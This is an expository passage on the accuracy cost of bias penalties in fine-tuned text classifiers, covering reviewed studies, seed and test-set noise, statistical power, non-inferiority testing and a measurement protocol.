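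Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, compared five existing methods. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 10,000 biographies from five medical occupations and 4,500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The court cases were grouped by whether the state being sued was Eastern European. They trained five seeds and averaged the three with the best validation scores. Only two methods are penalties on the loss. One penalises large scores, and the other uses a second network to guess whether the classifier will be right and penalises cases where that is easy to predict. The other three oversample rare combinations of group and label, replace gendered words, or reweight groups during training.

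The methods did not consistently make the models fairer. In a control experiment, Brandl and colleagues built a training set in which every nurse and psychologist was a woman and every surgeon, dentist and physician was a man. All five methods narrowed the gap between women and men compared with the baseline, but nearly all of them still had an F1 of zero on male nurses and between 15 and 49 on female surgeons. Only replacing gendered words raised both scores above 60.

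In *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, Iftimie and Zinn (2020) tried two adversarial penalties to reduce dialect bias, using about 100,000 tweets labelled normal, spam, abusive or hateful. One trains the adversary and the encoder in turns, and the other reverses the adversary's gradient. They report single figures with no measure of spread.

They first kept the original mix of labels within each dialect. Accuracy rose from 80.1% without a penalty to 81.4% with alternating training and 80.8% with gradient reversal. But the classifier wrongly labelled tweets as abusive about twice as often when they were in African American English. The rates were 8.9% and 4.5% without a penalty, 8.7% and 3.8% with alternating training, and 8.9% and 4.4% with gradient reversal.

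They then removed tweets until both dialects had the same mix of labels, which alone lowered the baseline's accuracy to 77.7%. Before this change, the penalties had neither reduced the group gaps nor lowered accuracy. Afterwards, the alternating penalty reduced the sum of three group gaps from 0.307 to 0.247 and lowered accuracy to 77.0%, while the reversal penalty reduced the sum to 0.258 and lowered accuracy to 74.9%. One of the three gaps, the difference in how often the model labelled each dialect abusive, still widened from 7.3 points to 10.0 (alternating) and 10.5 (reversal). The difference in how often it recognised normal tweets narrowed from 19.9 points to 13.5 and 15.0.

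### Raising the penalty strength

A sweep over λ should show how strong a penalty can get before it noticeably reduces accuracy. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* includes one for RoBERTa on HateXplain, with an adversary that predicts which group a post targets. A second term, held constant, trains the model to pick out the words that human annotators marked as evidence. For each group, the study scores how well the words the model relies on match the annotators' choices, and it defines the gap as the difference between the best and worst scores. This is an unusual definition, and it does not cover error rates.

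The main results and the appendix give different macro-F1 scores for what appears to be the same sweep:

| λ | Macro-F1, main results | Macro-F1, appendix | Explanation gap, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.2 | 75.4 | 0.061 |
| 0.1 | 73.7 | 74.5 | 0.048 |
| 0.3 | 73.8 | 72.5 | 0.037 |
| 0.5 | 73.9 | 73.4 | 0.030 |
| 1.0 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 0.024 |

At λ = 0.5, the setting the researchers recommend, the penalised model gains 0.7 points by one column and loses 2.0 by the other. Ordinary RoBERTa, without either extra term, also has two scores, 69.1 and 72.4. All the models used the same single seed, and the listed settings are 20 epochs (passes through the training data) for the penalised model and 10 for the ordinary ones. The sweep supports the claim that the explanation gap shrinks as λ rises, but it can't establish how much the penalty changes the score.

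*Task-Adaptive Debiasing with SCM for Sentiment Analysis* (2025) uses a word list to score each text for warmth and competence, and applies more adversarial pressure to texts with stronger stereotype cues. The tests covered product reviews, short movie phrases and social media posts. The penalty shrank gaps with little effect on accuracy where the cues were unrelated to sentiment, but tended to worsen both gaps and accuracy where the cues were closely tied to it. A fixed definition of a "moderate" λ is therefore of little use, because the same pressure can be harmless on one dataset and harmful on another.

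### Why a penalty might cost nothing

A small λ should be cheap for a mathematical reason. Let d be the distance that the penalty moves the model away from the baseline. If ordinary training has reached a minimum, cross-entropy is flat there, so for small d it rises roughly as c·d², where c depends on how sharply the loss curves. The penalty has no reason to be flat at the same point, so it falls roughly in proportion to d, as b·d. Training then minimises c·d² − λ·b·d, which gives:

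d = λb / 2c

rise in cross-entropy = λ²b² / 4c

fall in the penalty = λb² / 2c

With b = 1 and c = 2.5, a λ of 0.1 lowers the penalty by 0.02 and raises cross-entropy by 0.001. A λ of 1 lowers the penalty ten times as much, by 0.2, but raises cross-entropy a hundred times as much, by 0.1. The argument holds only near the minimum and only for training loss, and it fits adversarial penalties poorly because the adversary changes during training. It also implies that a λ too small to raise cross-entropy noticeably will usually remove only a little bias.

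The exception is when several models fit the data equally well. The penalty can then favour the least biased one without reducing accuracy, even if the models differ greatly in bias. Such models seem to exist. Bui and von der Wense (2024), in *The Trade-off between Performance, Efficiency, and Fairness in Adapter Modules*, fine-tuned four language models in different ways on the same data, without any penalty, and averaged the results over five seeds. On average, task scores differed by less than 1% for almost all models, but on HateXplain the equalised odds gap differed by as much as 4.9 points for religion and 4.7 for race. If changing the training method can shift the gap that much with little effect on accuracy, a penalty designed to reduce the gap might be able to do the same.

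A penalty can also improve held-out performance by discouraging shortcuts, such as flagging every post that contains a group's name. When a clear insult follows the name, the insult is enough to classify the post, so penalizing the name's importance leaves the prediction unchanged. The penalty prevents a mistake when a harmless post contains the name, and causes one only when the name is the deciding evidence in a hateful post. The net effect on accuracy depends on how common these cases are in the test data. With a random split, the shortcut works about as well on test posts as on training posts, so the benefit should be larger on new kinds of text, such as the news articles Kennedy and colleagues used.

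A related explanation is that the penalty reduces overfitting. Attanasio and colleagues identified the words on which an ordinary fine-tuned BERT had the narrowest attention. These words appeared in only 4.7% of documents on average but were strongly associated with the hateful class (96% for "shut"). A model trained on 4,000 tweets can easily give such words too much weight. When the penalized model beat the ordinary one, about 95% of the difference came from non-hateful tweets, which is consistent with the penalty reducing excess weight on single words.

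One of the penalties that Brandl and colleagues tested, spectral decoupling, shows how this can work without any information about groups. It adds the squared size of the model's scores to the loss. For a two-category task with a single score z in favour of the correct label, the loss on one example is:

log(1 + e^(−z)) + (λ/2)z²

Without the second term, raising z always lowers the loss, so training keeps making the model more confident. With λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest at z ≈ 1.63, a probability of about 84%. The prediction is still correct, so accuracy on that example doesn't change. The idea is that a model that becomes certain from one easy cue stops learning from the others, because a confident correct prediction produces almost no gradient. Limiting the model's confidence lets it keep learning from the other cues.

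If reduced overfitting explains the gains, they should be largest on small datasets. The results fit this pattern. Penalties raised F1 for Kennedy and colleagues and for Attanasio and colleagues, who used between 4,000 and about 24,000 training texts. Iskander and colleagues trained for only one epoch on roughly 65,000 tweets or 256,000 biographies, and accuracy fell every time. But the penalties, tasks and rules for choosing λ also differed, so dataset size may not be the reason.

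### Larger models and low-rank adaptation

Developers who turn a large language model into a classifier often don't update all its weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains a small correction to it:

W = W₀ + BA

B and A are narrow matrices whose product has the same shape as W₀. For a 768 × 768 matrix in BERT, full fine-tuning adjusts 589,824 weights, while LoRA with 16 columns in B and 16 rows in A adjusts 24,576. LoRA lies between a frozen encoder and full fine-tuning because a penalty can change the representation h, but only through these restricted corrections.

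LoRA can change bias even without a penalty. Bui and von der Wense found that LoRA and a similar method had little effect on the gaps when the fully fine-tuned model was already close to fair, but could shrink or widen them a lot when that model was strongly biased. A model trained with LoRA and a penalty therefore has to be compared with one trained with LoRA alone. Otherwise, the comparison mixes the effect of the penalty with the effect of LoRA.

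Some direct evidence on penalties combined with LoRA comes from image classification. In *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints*, Kamalaruban, Anderson and colleagues (2025) adapted an image model with 86 million weights to classify faces, with gender as the group, and averaged results over three seeds. An adversarial method lowered accuracy from 89.7% to 87.2% on identifying people over 40. On recognising baldness, which is rare in the data, it lowered accuracy from 98.3% to 95.0% and F1 from 71.3 to 46.2. It reduced some gaps between genders, but only in some cases. A different penalty first trains a LoRA correction that predicts gender, then discourages the task's correction from overlapping with it. This penalty reduced bias consistently, with 89.9% accuracy on the age task. The effect on accuracy therefore depended heavily on the penalty, even with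 the same model and fine-tuning method.

For large language models, recent work has concentrated on other remedies. Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Meets Extrinsic Fairness*, used unlearning. Before training the classifier, they trained the language model to consider "men" and "women" about equally likely as answers to questions such as who is wealthy. They then used LoRA to fine-tune the model on financial records written out as sentences. The unlearning stage penalises unequal probabilities, but the classifier's own loss contains no bias penalty. These are averages over three splits of the data, before and after unlearning:

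| Model | Accuracy, income (%) | Demographic parity gap, income (points) | Accuracy, credit risk (%) | Demographic parity gap, credit risk (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion weights | 83.8 → 83.8 | 30.8 → 30.3 | 67.1 → 68.0 | 5.0 → 11.8 |
| Phi-3, 3.8 billion | 80.0 → 80.8 | 34.2 → 33.1 | 68.0 → 65.5 | 13.8 → 7.0 |
| Gemma-2, 2 billion | 83.7 → 83.7 | 31.3 → 30.3 | 67.3 → 63.7 | 10.7 → 7.8 |

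On the income dataset, unlearning did not reduce accuracy and barely changed the gap. On the much smaller credit dataset, the two models whose gaps shrank also lost accuracy, and the gap grew in the one that gained accuracy. Arzaghi and colleagues also report an 82% reduction in the demographic parity gap, but for that result they combined unlearning with data augmentation (adding copies of the records with the gender switched) on a frozen Llama.

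*On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (2025) describes another remedy. The researchers fine-tuned a separate model for each group, subtracted the pretrained weights from each, and added the differences back to the pretrained model. The λ in this method scales those differences and is not the weight of a penalty. With DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, accuracy on Civil Comments stayed within about 1.1 points of ordinary fine-tuning or LoRA, and the demographic parity gaps for gender and race fell by 41% to 58%. Toxic comments are rare in that dataset, so a model could narrow the gaps similarly just by flagging fewer comments, with little effect on accuracy. A smaller test with Qwen-2.5 (half a billion weights) showed the same general trade-off.

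None of these experiments puts a bias penalty in the loss of a large language model fine-tuned to classify text, so they don't show whether scale changes the cost. Scale could raise or lower it. A larger model can use more cues, so losing one should matter less, but it may also have more ways to satisfy a penalty without treating groups more equally. The closest comparison for text is between Iskander and colleagues' two encoders, BERT and DeBERTa, both small by current standards. DeBERTa lost about as much accuracy as BERT on occupations and less on sentiment.

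### Penalties that cost nothing because they change nothing

A penalty with λ close to zero doesn't reduce accuracy, and neither does one that acts on something the classifier doesn't use. A small loss of accuracy is therefore only worth reporting alongside a reduction in bias. Iftimie and Zinn's first experiment doesn't meet this standard. The penalty appeared to work, since the adversary's accuracy at identifying dialect fell from 83% to below 35% in most cases. But with two dialects, a score that low means that the encoder had caused this particular adversary to make errors, not that it had removed the dialect information.

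Methods that try to remove bias from the encoder before fine-tuning can fail in the same way. In *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023) removed the directions associated with gender, race or religion from the representations of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, then fine-tuned the models on Jigsaw comments. AUC hardly changed, and it rose slightly after they removed the gender directions. Most of their measures showed no improvement in fairness for the group in question. Elsafoury and colleagues suspect that the removal is superficial. Fine-tuning could also restore the association, because the toxic comments in the training data still mention some groups more often than others. Balancing the number of training examples about each group worked better.

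Kennedy and colleagues substantially reduced bias on Gab posts they had not used for training, and Attanasio and colleagues did the same on English tweets. Iskander and colleagues' penalty also reduced the gap in all four settings, but not by much and with some loss of accuracy.

### Who chooses λ

Researchers who propose a penalty want it to look good. Even without being dishonest, they can try many values of λ and report one at which the task score happens to be high. They can also put more effort into tuning their own method than into tuning the baseline or a competitor's penalty.

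Kennedy and colleagues reported a small gain from their penalty, while a team promoting a rival method reported a loss of 12 points. Both results may be accurate because the datasets differed, but each team's figures favoured its own method, which gives some grounds for concern. The most favourable score in the HateXplain sweep also depends on which of two conflicting sets of results is right. In the appendix, validation F1 was highest at λ = 0, so a developer who cared only about task performance would have used no penalty.

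Studies of other people's methods are less exposed to this problem. Brandl and colleagues, like Iftimie and Zinn, had no penalty of their own to promote, and both teams found it harder to reduce bias with the methods than to maintain accuracy. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, which tests a new penalty on court cases, draws the same conclusion from Brandl and colleagues' work. If this is typical, published accuracy losses may be roughly right for the penalties as tested, but the published reductions in bias may be too optimistic.

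Fixing the selection rule in advance removes much of the freedom in choosing a setting. Iskander and colleagues used such a rule. It didn't need group labels for the validation data, but it guaranteed that any loss of accuracy would be small. A developer could instead set a target for the group gap on validation data and choose the smallest λ that meets it before looking at the test score. If a penalty had preserved accuracy only because it was weak, the target would require a stronger one, and the test score would show any loss.

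## Telling a real cost from random variation

Many published drops in accuracy are between half a point and two points, and differences of that size can appear even when a penalty has no effect. A classifier's score depends partly on which texts happen to be in the test set, the random seed, and how many values of the penalty weight λ the researchers tried before they reported one.

### Noise from the test set

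A test set is a sample of the texts that a classifier could meet. Suppose a classifier is right about a share p of n independent texts. The standard error is the typical distance between this measured accuracy and the accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar texts:

standard error of an accuracy = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a classifier with 80% accuracy on 1,000 texts, the standard error of the accuracy is 1.3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from 77.5% to 82.5%. If researchers tested two such classifiers on separate sets of 1,000 texts, the standard error of the difference would be √2 times as large, or 1.8 points.

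Researchers normally test the baseline and the penalised model on the same texts, though, and both models tend to get the easy ones right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working with the difference on each text, which removes the variation that the models share. Let b be the share of texts that only the baseline classifies correctly, and c the share that only the penalised model does. Then:

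accuracy cost = b − c

standard error of the cost = √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

Suppose the baseline and the penalized model differ in correctness on 100 of 1,000 texts, and the baseline is right on 60 of those. The measured drop in accuracy is 2 points with a standard error of 1 point, so the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 4 points (the 95% interval).

Macro-F1 has no formula this simple, so researchers use a paired bootstrap. They draw 1,000 texts at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, score both models on the same draw, and record the difference. After several thousand draws, they take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

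Both methods assume that the texts are independent, which is false for tests built from templates. HateCheck's 126 neutral statements are only 18 different sentences, each in seven versions. A model that misclassifies one version may well misclassify all seven. Miller found that allowing for such clusters raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Resampling whole clusters instead of single texts corrects the error estimate. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with questions that come in several paraphrases, and the same approach would suit sentences that differ only in an identity term.

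### Why group gaps are noisier

A gap between groups is measured on only part of the test set. If a classifier recognises 80% of the toxic comments about a group and the test set contains 50 of them, the standard error of that rate is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 points. With 500 toxic comments in the comparison group, the standard error of the gap is 5.9 points, almost all of it from the smaller group. Adding comments about the larger group would barely reduce it. Reducing the standard error of the smaller group's rate to 1 point would take 1,600 toxic comments about that group.

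Comparing the two models on the same texts helps less for measuring the gap than for measuring accuracy. If one model is right and the other wrong on 10% of the 50 comments, the change in that group's true positive rate still has a standard error of about 4.5 points. A penalty that narrowed the gap by 3 points would often appear to widen it.

Measured gaps are also too large on average, because researchers report their absolute size. In the example above, a classifier with no real gap would show an average gap of about 4.7 points. The overestimate grows if researchers measure equalised odds by taking the larger of two noisy gaps. It also grows if they take a root mean square over 28 occupations, since squaring stops positive and negative errors from cancelling out.

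### What changes when only the seed changes

Baldini and colleagues fine-tuned the same models repeatedly with different random seeds, which determined the order of the training batches and the initial weights of the classification layers. For DeBERTa-large on HateXplain, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on toxic and harmless posts) stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, but the equalised odds gap for posts that mention religion ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. None of these models had a bias penalty, so a researcher comparing one model trained without a penalty to one trained with it could have seen the gap fall by 0.19 because of the seeds alone. On the much larger Jigsaw dataset, the gap varied by up to 0.05.

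The gap can move this much without affecting accuracy because the group is small. If a new seed makes the model miss five more of the 50 toxic comments about a group but corrects five errors on other comments, accuracy stays the same and the group's true positive rate falls by 10 points. Fine-tuned models do make different errors with different seeds. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on 13 standard language tasks. On one set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.24 points, yet any two runs disagreed on about 5% of the answers. Across the tasks, the standard deviation ranged from 0.07 to 18 points, and the highest values probably come from runs that failed to learn the task.

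Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, looked for the source of the variation. They trained small networks on census records and face images, 50 times for each condition. When they varied only the initial weights, the group gap changed little from run to run. When they varied only the order of the training examples, it changed as much as when they varied both, and the last few batches had the most influence. Predictions were least stable for women with high incomes, the rarest combination of group and label, and this makes the gap unstable too.

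Because the order matters so much, they suggest measuring the gap at many different epochs of a single run instead of training many models. In their data, the two methods gave nearly the same distribution of gaps. But their networks trained for 300 epochs and had settled by the hundredth. A BERT classifier usually trains for one to four epochs, so the shortcut doesn't carry over directly.

In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) found the same pattern in a much larger model, a speech recogniser with two billion weights, which they adapted using six seeds. Every run started from the same weights, so the seed could change only the order of the data and the dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Across seeds, the error rate varied by only 0.04 points on recordings like the training data, but by 4.68 points for Black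 speakers, the group with the highest error rate, in a different collection. A bootstrap interval from a single run was 1.76 points wide, so it badly understated the uncertainty.

A larger test set doesn't reduce the variation across seeds. When Ginjala and colleagues increased the number of recordings in their accent test from 2,333 to 8,998, the bootstrap interval for the gap became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation across seeds hardly changed. When they roughly doubled the training set with more varied data, the choice of seed mattered less on most measures, but not all.

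Sometimes overall accuracy also varies with the random seed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek and built five new training sets to fix what looked like a loss of accuracy. Then they retrained one model with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point spread was larger than any effect they had been trying to explain. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model's harmfulness score after fine-tuning ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed.

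Averaging over seeds reduces this noise but not the noise from the test set. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes a similar distinction for chatbots, whose answers vary each time they are asked. For a cost averaged over S pairs of fine-tuned models, it looks like this:

(standard error)² = (seed standard deviation)² / S + (test-set standard error)²

Suppose the cost varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the finite test set adds a standard error of 0.7 points. The combined standard error is 0.97 points with five seeds and 0.78 with twenty. Reducing it below 0.7 requires more test texts, however many seeds are used.

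### Picking the best of several penalties

Researchers can also mistake chance for an improvement if they try several values of λ, pick the best one on the test set, and report that same score. Suppose λ has no effect and each score has random noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of four scores will then be about 1 point above the true value on average, and the best of ten about 1.5 points above it.

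The FairCLIP paper reported that its bias penalty improved both the accuracy and the fairness of a model that detects glaucoma from eye scans. Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, found that the original code selected models on the test set. They selected on the validation set instead and ran each experiment three times. AUC was 70.1 with ordinary fine-tuning and between 64.2 and 66.3 with the penalty, depending on which attribute it targeted. Gaps between groups narrowed for ethnicity and language but widened for race and gender, and the differences were often no larger than the standard deviations. The penalty made the groups' scores more similar, as intended, but that didn't reliably make the predictions fairer.

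Selecting on validation data keeps this luck out of the reported score, but the comparison can still be unequal. If researchers train four penalised models and keep the best, they have four chances to get a good training run, while a baseline trained once has one. Some of the best run's advantage is real and shows up on the test set. The penalty then gets credit for a gain that would also have come from training the baseline four times and keeping the best.

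### A legal classifier with five seeds

*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (October 2026) is unusually useful here because it reports the result for every seed. The researchers fine-tuned LegalBERT, a version of BERT pretrained on legal text, to predict which of ten articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a case involved. They used 9,000 cases for training and 1,000 each for validation and testing.

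Their penalty uses 38 pairs of opposites related to warmth or competence, such as "kind" and "cruel" or "skilled" and "unskilled". For the pairs that occur in a batch, it compares the model's representations of the two words:

penalty = average of max(0, cosine similarity + 0.5)

A pair with a similarity of 0.3 adds 0.8 to the sum being averaged. The penalty is zero only when every pair has a similarity of −0.5 or less, so training pushes the opposites apart. The formula has no term for social groups or for the predictions.

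For each seed, the researchers tried four values of λ and kept the one with the best validation macro-F1. These are the differences on the test set, where a negative number means that the penalised model did worse:

| Seed | Chosen λ | Difference in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.1 | +0.014 |
| 13 | 0.05 | −0.026 |
| 7 | 0.01 | −0.028 |
| 21 | 0.5 | −0.008 |
| 100 | 0.5 | −0.024 |

The researchers initially had results only for seed 42, where the penalty appeared to improve the classifier. Over five seeds, however, macro-F1 averaged 0.670 for the baseline and 0.656 for the penalised model, a loss of 0.014.

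Every value of λ gave the best result for at least one seed, as one would expect if λ made little difference and the ranking were due to chance. The study suggests that only the strongest penalty lowers validation scores, but it bases this on seed 42, and the strongest penalty gave the best result for two of the other four seeds. The penalised model also had four attempts per seed, while the baseline had one. If this affected the comparison, it made the loss look smaller than it was.

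The researchers repeated the experiment with a control penalty that used the same words and formula but paired the words at random, so it might push "kind" away from "thorough". This control had its own baseline, trained the same way with the same five seeds. Macro-F1 was 0.661 for that baseline and 0.657 with the shuffled pairs, a loss of only 0.004.

The two baselines should have been identical, but their averages differ by 0.009, almost two thirds of the loss under investigation. Measured against the control's baseline, the original penalty would have lost only 0.005. The baselines probably differ because operations on a graphics processor can run in a slightly different order each time, even with the same seed, and small differences grow during training. This would also explain why using the same seeds for both models did so little to reduce random variation in the comparison. The five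 differences have a standard deviation of 0.018, about what two unrelated sets of runs would produce.

The penalty did not make the model fairer. The researchers had decided in advance that the demographic parity gap would have to fall by at least 0.05 to matter. Averaged over the seven articles with enough cases, the gap rose from 0.149 to 0.156 for gender and fell from 0.119 to 0.117 for ethnicity. The equalised odds gap shrank for gender and grew for ethnicity. None of the four values of λ brought the demographic parity gap meaningfully below the baseline's. Neither the shuffled pairs nor a penalty on pairs such as "man" and "woman" made a clear difference.

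We can learn little about women and men from the gender result, because the researchers put a case in the protected group if it contained any of 40 words, including both "she" and "he". They therefore compared 931 cases that mention gender with 69 that don't. The ethnicity groups, with 136 and 864 cases, are a better test.

The study also shows that comparing a single pair of models can be misleading. For each seed and article, the researchers calculated a paired bootstrap interval for the change in the demographic parity gap. These intervals account for variation in the test cases but not between training runs. If the penalty had no effect and the test set were the only source of noise, about 3 or 4 of the 70 intervals would exclude zero. Thirteen did, but not consistently for the same articles or in the same direction. With seed 42, the ethnicity gap for the right to a fair trial fell by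 0.059, with an interval from 0.019 to 0.099. That result would look convincing on its own, but the interval for this article included zero for three of the five seeds.

### What the five differences can establish

The study doesn't give a confidence interval for the loss of macro-F1, but the five differences are enough to calculate one. Their mean is −0.0144 and their standard deviation is 0.0177. Dividing the standard deviation by √5 gives a standard error of 0.0079. With only five values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78, not 1.96, because the standard deviation is itself uncertain:

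−0.0144 ± 2.78 × 0.0079 = −0.036 to +0.008

The interval contains both zero and −0.03, so these data don't establish that the penalty reduces macro-F1, but they don't rule out a loss of three points either. The interval also somewhat understates the uncertainty, because all five pairs of models used the same 1,000 test cases, and some articles are rare. Only five of the test cases involve Article 9, yet Article 9 counts for a tenth of macro-F1.

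The researchers correctly write that the penalty "neither reliably helps nor reliably harms" macro-F1, but they also call classification performance unchanged and the penalty performance-neutral. Those claims require evidence that any loss is small. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted a loss of less than 0.03, but the interval includes larger losses.

They also explain why they don't rely on a signed-rank test, a common way to compare two models over several seeds. The test ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of the positive and negative ones. If the penalty had no effect, each of the five differences would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so all 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs would be equally likely. The two most extreme patterns, all losses and all gains, have a combined probability of 2/32, or 0.0625. The p-value is the probability of a result at least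 as extreme as the observed one if there is no effect, so with five seeds it can't fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, however much the penalty reduces accuracy. With the study's actual differences, it is 0.19. A significant result requires at least six seeds, and with exactly six, all the differences must have the same sign.

### Statistical power

The power of an experiment is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. If the true loss were 0.03 and the differences varied as much as they did here, a t-test on five seeds would give a significant result about 80% of the time. With a true loss of 0.015, it would do so only about 30% of the time, and researchers could easily take the lack of a significant difference as evidence that the penalty does not reduce accuracy. Detecting a loss of 0.015 with 80% power would take about 13 seeds.

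Five seeds can be enough to detect larger effects. The legal study also measured how well a prediction can be reproduced using only the words that an explanation method ranks highest. The penalty made this worse for all five seeds, and the change was clearly larger than the variation between runs.

Miller gives a formula for the number of test texts. When every prediction is either right or wrong and the models differ in correctness on a share q of the texts, it becomes approximately:

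n = 7.85 × q / (cost to detect)²

The factor 7.85 corresponds to 80% power at the usual 5% threshold. With q = 0.10, detecting a 3-point drop in accuracy takes about 870 test texts, a 2-point drop about 2,000, and a 1-point drop about 7,850. A dataset with 1,000 test texts is therefore too small to detect many of the drops researchers debate. These figures are for comparing two particular models and don't account for variation between random seeds.

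Kirouane and Petrocheilos did the same kind of calculation for seeds. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points, they would have needed about 11 seeds per version to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points, but they could not run even 11.

In Kennedy and colleagues' hate speech experiments on Gab, the baseline's F1 had a standard deviation of 3.1 points over ten runs. If the penalised models varied as much, the difference between two averages has a 95% interval of about 2.9 points to each side. The gain of 1.6 points at λ = 0.1 could then be anything from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 4.5, and the loss of 1.2 points at λ = 1 is equally uncertain. But the losses of 3.8 points with the simpler penalty and 4.5 points from deleting group names are too large to attribute to random seeds. The data therefore show that some ways of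 reducing bias lower F1 more than others, but they don't show that the best one leaves F1 intact.

### Showing that a cost is small

An ordinary significance test assumes that the penalty does not reduce accuracy and looks for evidence that it does. Using few seeds and few texts makes that evidence harder to find, so researchers who want to find no loss can benefit from a small, noisy experiment. A non-inferiority test instead assumes that the loss is at least as large as some margin, and the researchers have to show that it is smaller. They set the margin at the largest loss they would accept and conclude that the penalised model is not inferior only if the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below that margin.

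With a margin of 0.03, the penalised legal classifier fails this test because the interval extends to −0.036. The test is often one-sided, since only a loss matters, and at the 5% level this moves the limit to −0.031. The classifier still fails, but narrowly, and a few more seeds might well have shown whether the loss is within the margin.

Researchers must choose the margin before they see the results. Otherwise, they could pick 0.04 here just to make the result pass. The margin should depend on the consequences of errors. On a site with a million comments a day, losing one percentage point of accuracy means 10,000 more mistakes daily. A small forum with human moderators might accept a larger loss in return for fairer treatment.

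Researchers also need to choose the smallest reduction in the group gap that matters and check whether the interval for the change lies beyond it. The legal study did set such a threshold, and its evidence on fairness is stronger than its evidence on performance. For ethnicity, the averages and standard deviations over the five seeds imply an interval of roughly −0.015 to +0.011 for the change in the demographic parity gap. This rules out a reduction of 0.05, at least for this test set.

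### A protocol for measuring the cost

These steps deal with each source of noise in turn:

1. Before training the penalised models, write down the main score, the acceptable loss, the smallest useful reduction in the gap, and the values of λ to try.

2. Train the baseline with about five seeds. Use the spread of the validation scores and the share of texts on which two runs disagree to estimate how many seeds and test texts the experiment needs. If the test set has only 50 examples of the rarest combination of group and label, collect more or accept that the gap will remain uncertain.

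3. Give the baseline as many tuning runs as the penalised model. If the penalised model gets four values of λ, the baseline can get four settings of an ordinary regulariser such as dropout. This also tests whether the penalty does more than reduce overfitting.

4. Choose λ using validation data only, by a rule that includes the group gap. The legal study chose it by macro-F1 alone, which favours penalties that do little.

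5. Train the chosen versions again with new seeds, so that a lucky run during tuning doesn't count towards the result. Use the same seeds, data split and order of examples for the baseline and the penalised model. Matching may not reduce the noise much, but it costs nothing.

6. Decide in advance what counts as a failed run, and apply the rule equally to both versions. Baldini and colleagues left out up to five failed runs per dataset. If a penalty makes training fail more often, leaving those runs out hides part of its cost, so report how many there were.

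7. Train a control penalty with the same formula and strengths but without the information about bias, for example with shuffled word pairs or randomly reassigned group labels. If it has the same effect as the real penalty, the effect has nothing to do with bias. Also compare two sets of baseline runs with each other. The difference between them shows how large a "cost" can be when there is no penalty at all.

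8. Use the test set once. Calculate intervals for both the cost and the change in the gap, allowing for seeds as well as texts. One method is a bootstrap that resamples the seeds and the texts together, although it gives intervals that are too narrow when there are only a few seeds.

9. Publish the result for every seed. If the interval for the cost lies entirely above zero, there is a cost. If it lies entirely below the acceptable loss, the cost is small enough. Both can be true at once, and if neither is, the experiment hasn't answered the question.

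This is practical for classifiers the size of BERT. Each run on HateXplain took Baldini and colleagues between ten minutes and an hour, so 13 seeds for each of three versions would take less than two days on one graphics processor. Their largest models took up to 24 hours per run on Jigsaw, and at that rate the same experiment would take more than a month. Researchers who only have time for two or three runs of that size can still report the differences, but so few runs can't show that the penalty leaves accuracy unchanged.

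## Which held-out measure to use: validation loss, accuracy, F1 or group scores

Even with many seeds and a very large test set, a penalised model can look worse than its baseline on one measure and better on another. Validation loss, which developers usually watch during training, is the easiest measure to misread.

### Comparing like with like

Training software often computes "validation loss" by applying the training objective to the validation data. For the baseline, this is plain cross-entropy, but for a penalised model it also includes λ times the penalty.

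Suppose the baseline has a cross-entropy of 0.40, and the penalised model has a cross-entropy of 0.41 and a penalty of 0.05, with λ = 1. The software reports losses of 0.40 and 0.46, so the penalised model appears worse by 0.06, but 0.05 of that is the penalty.

The mistake can also favour the penalised model. Adversarial training subtracts λ times the adversary's loss. If the penalised model's cross-entropy is 0.41, the adversary's loss is 0.69 and λ = 0.5, the total is about 0.07. This looks far better than the unpenalised model's 0.40, although the penalised model is slightly worse. Developers should calculate plain, unweighted cross-entropy for both models.

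### The same decisions with a different loss

Plain cross-entropy still isn't a measure of correct decisions. Suppose a classifier with two categories is right on 90% of texts and always gives its chosen label the same probability:

| Probability of the chosen label | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | Part due to wrong confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 90% | 0.346 | 0.021 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 0.325 | 0 |
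| 0.70 | 90% | 0.441 | 0.116 |

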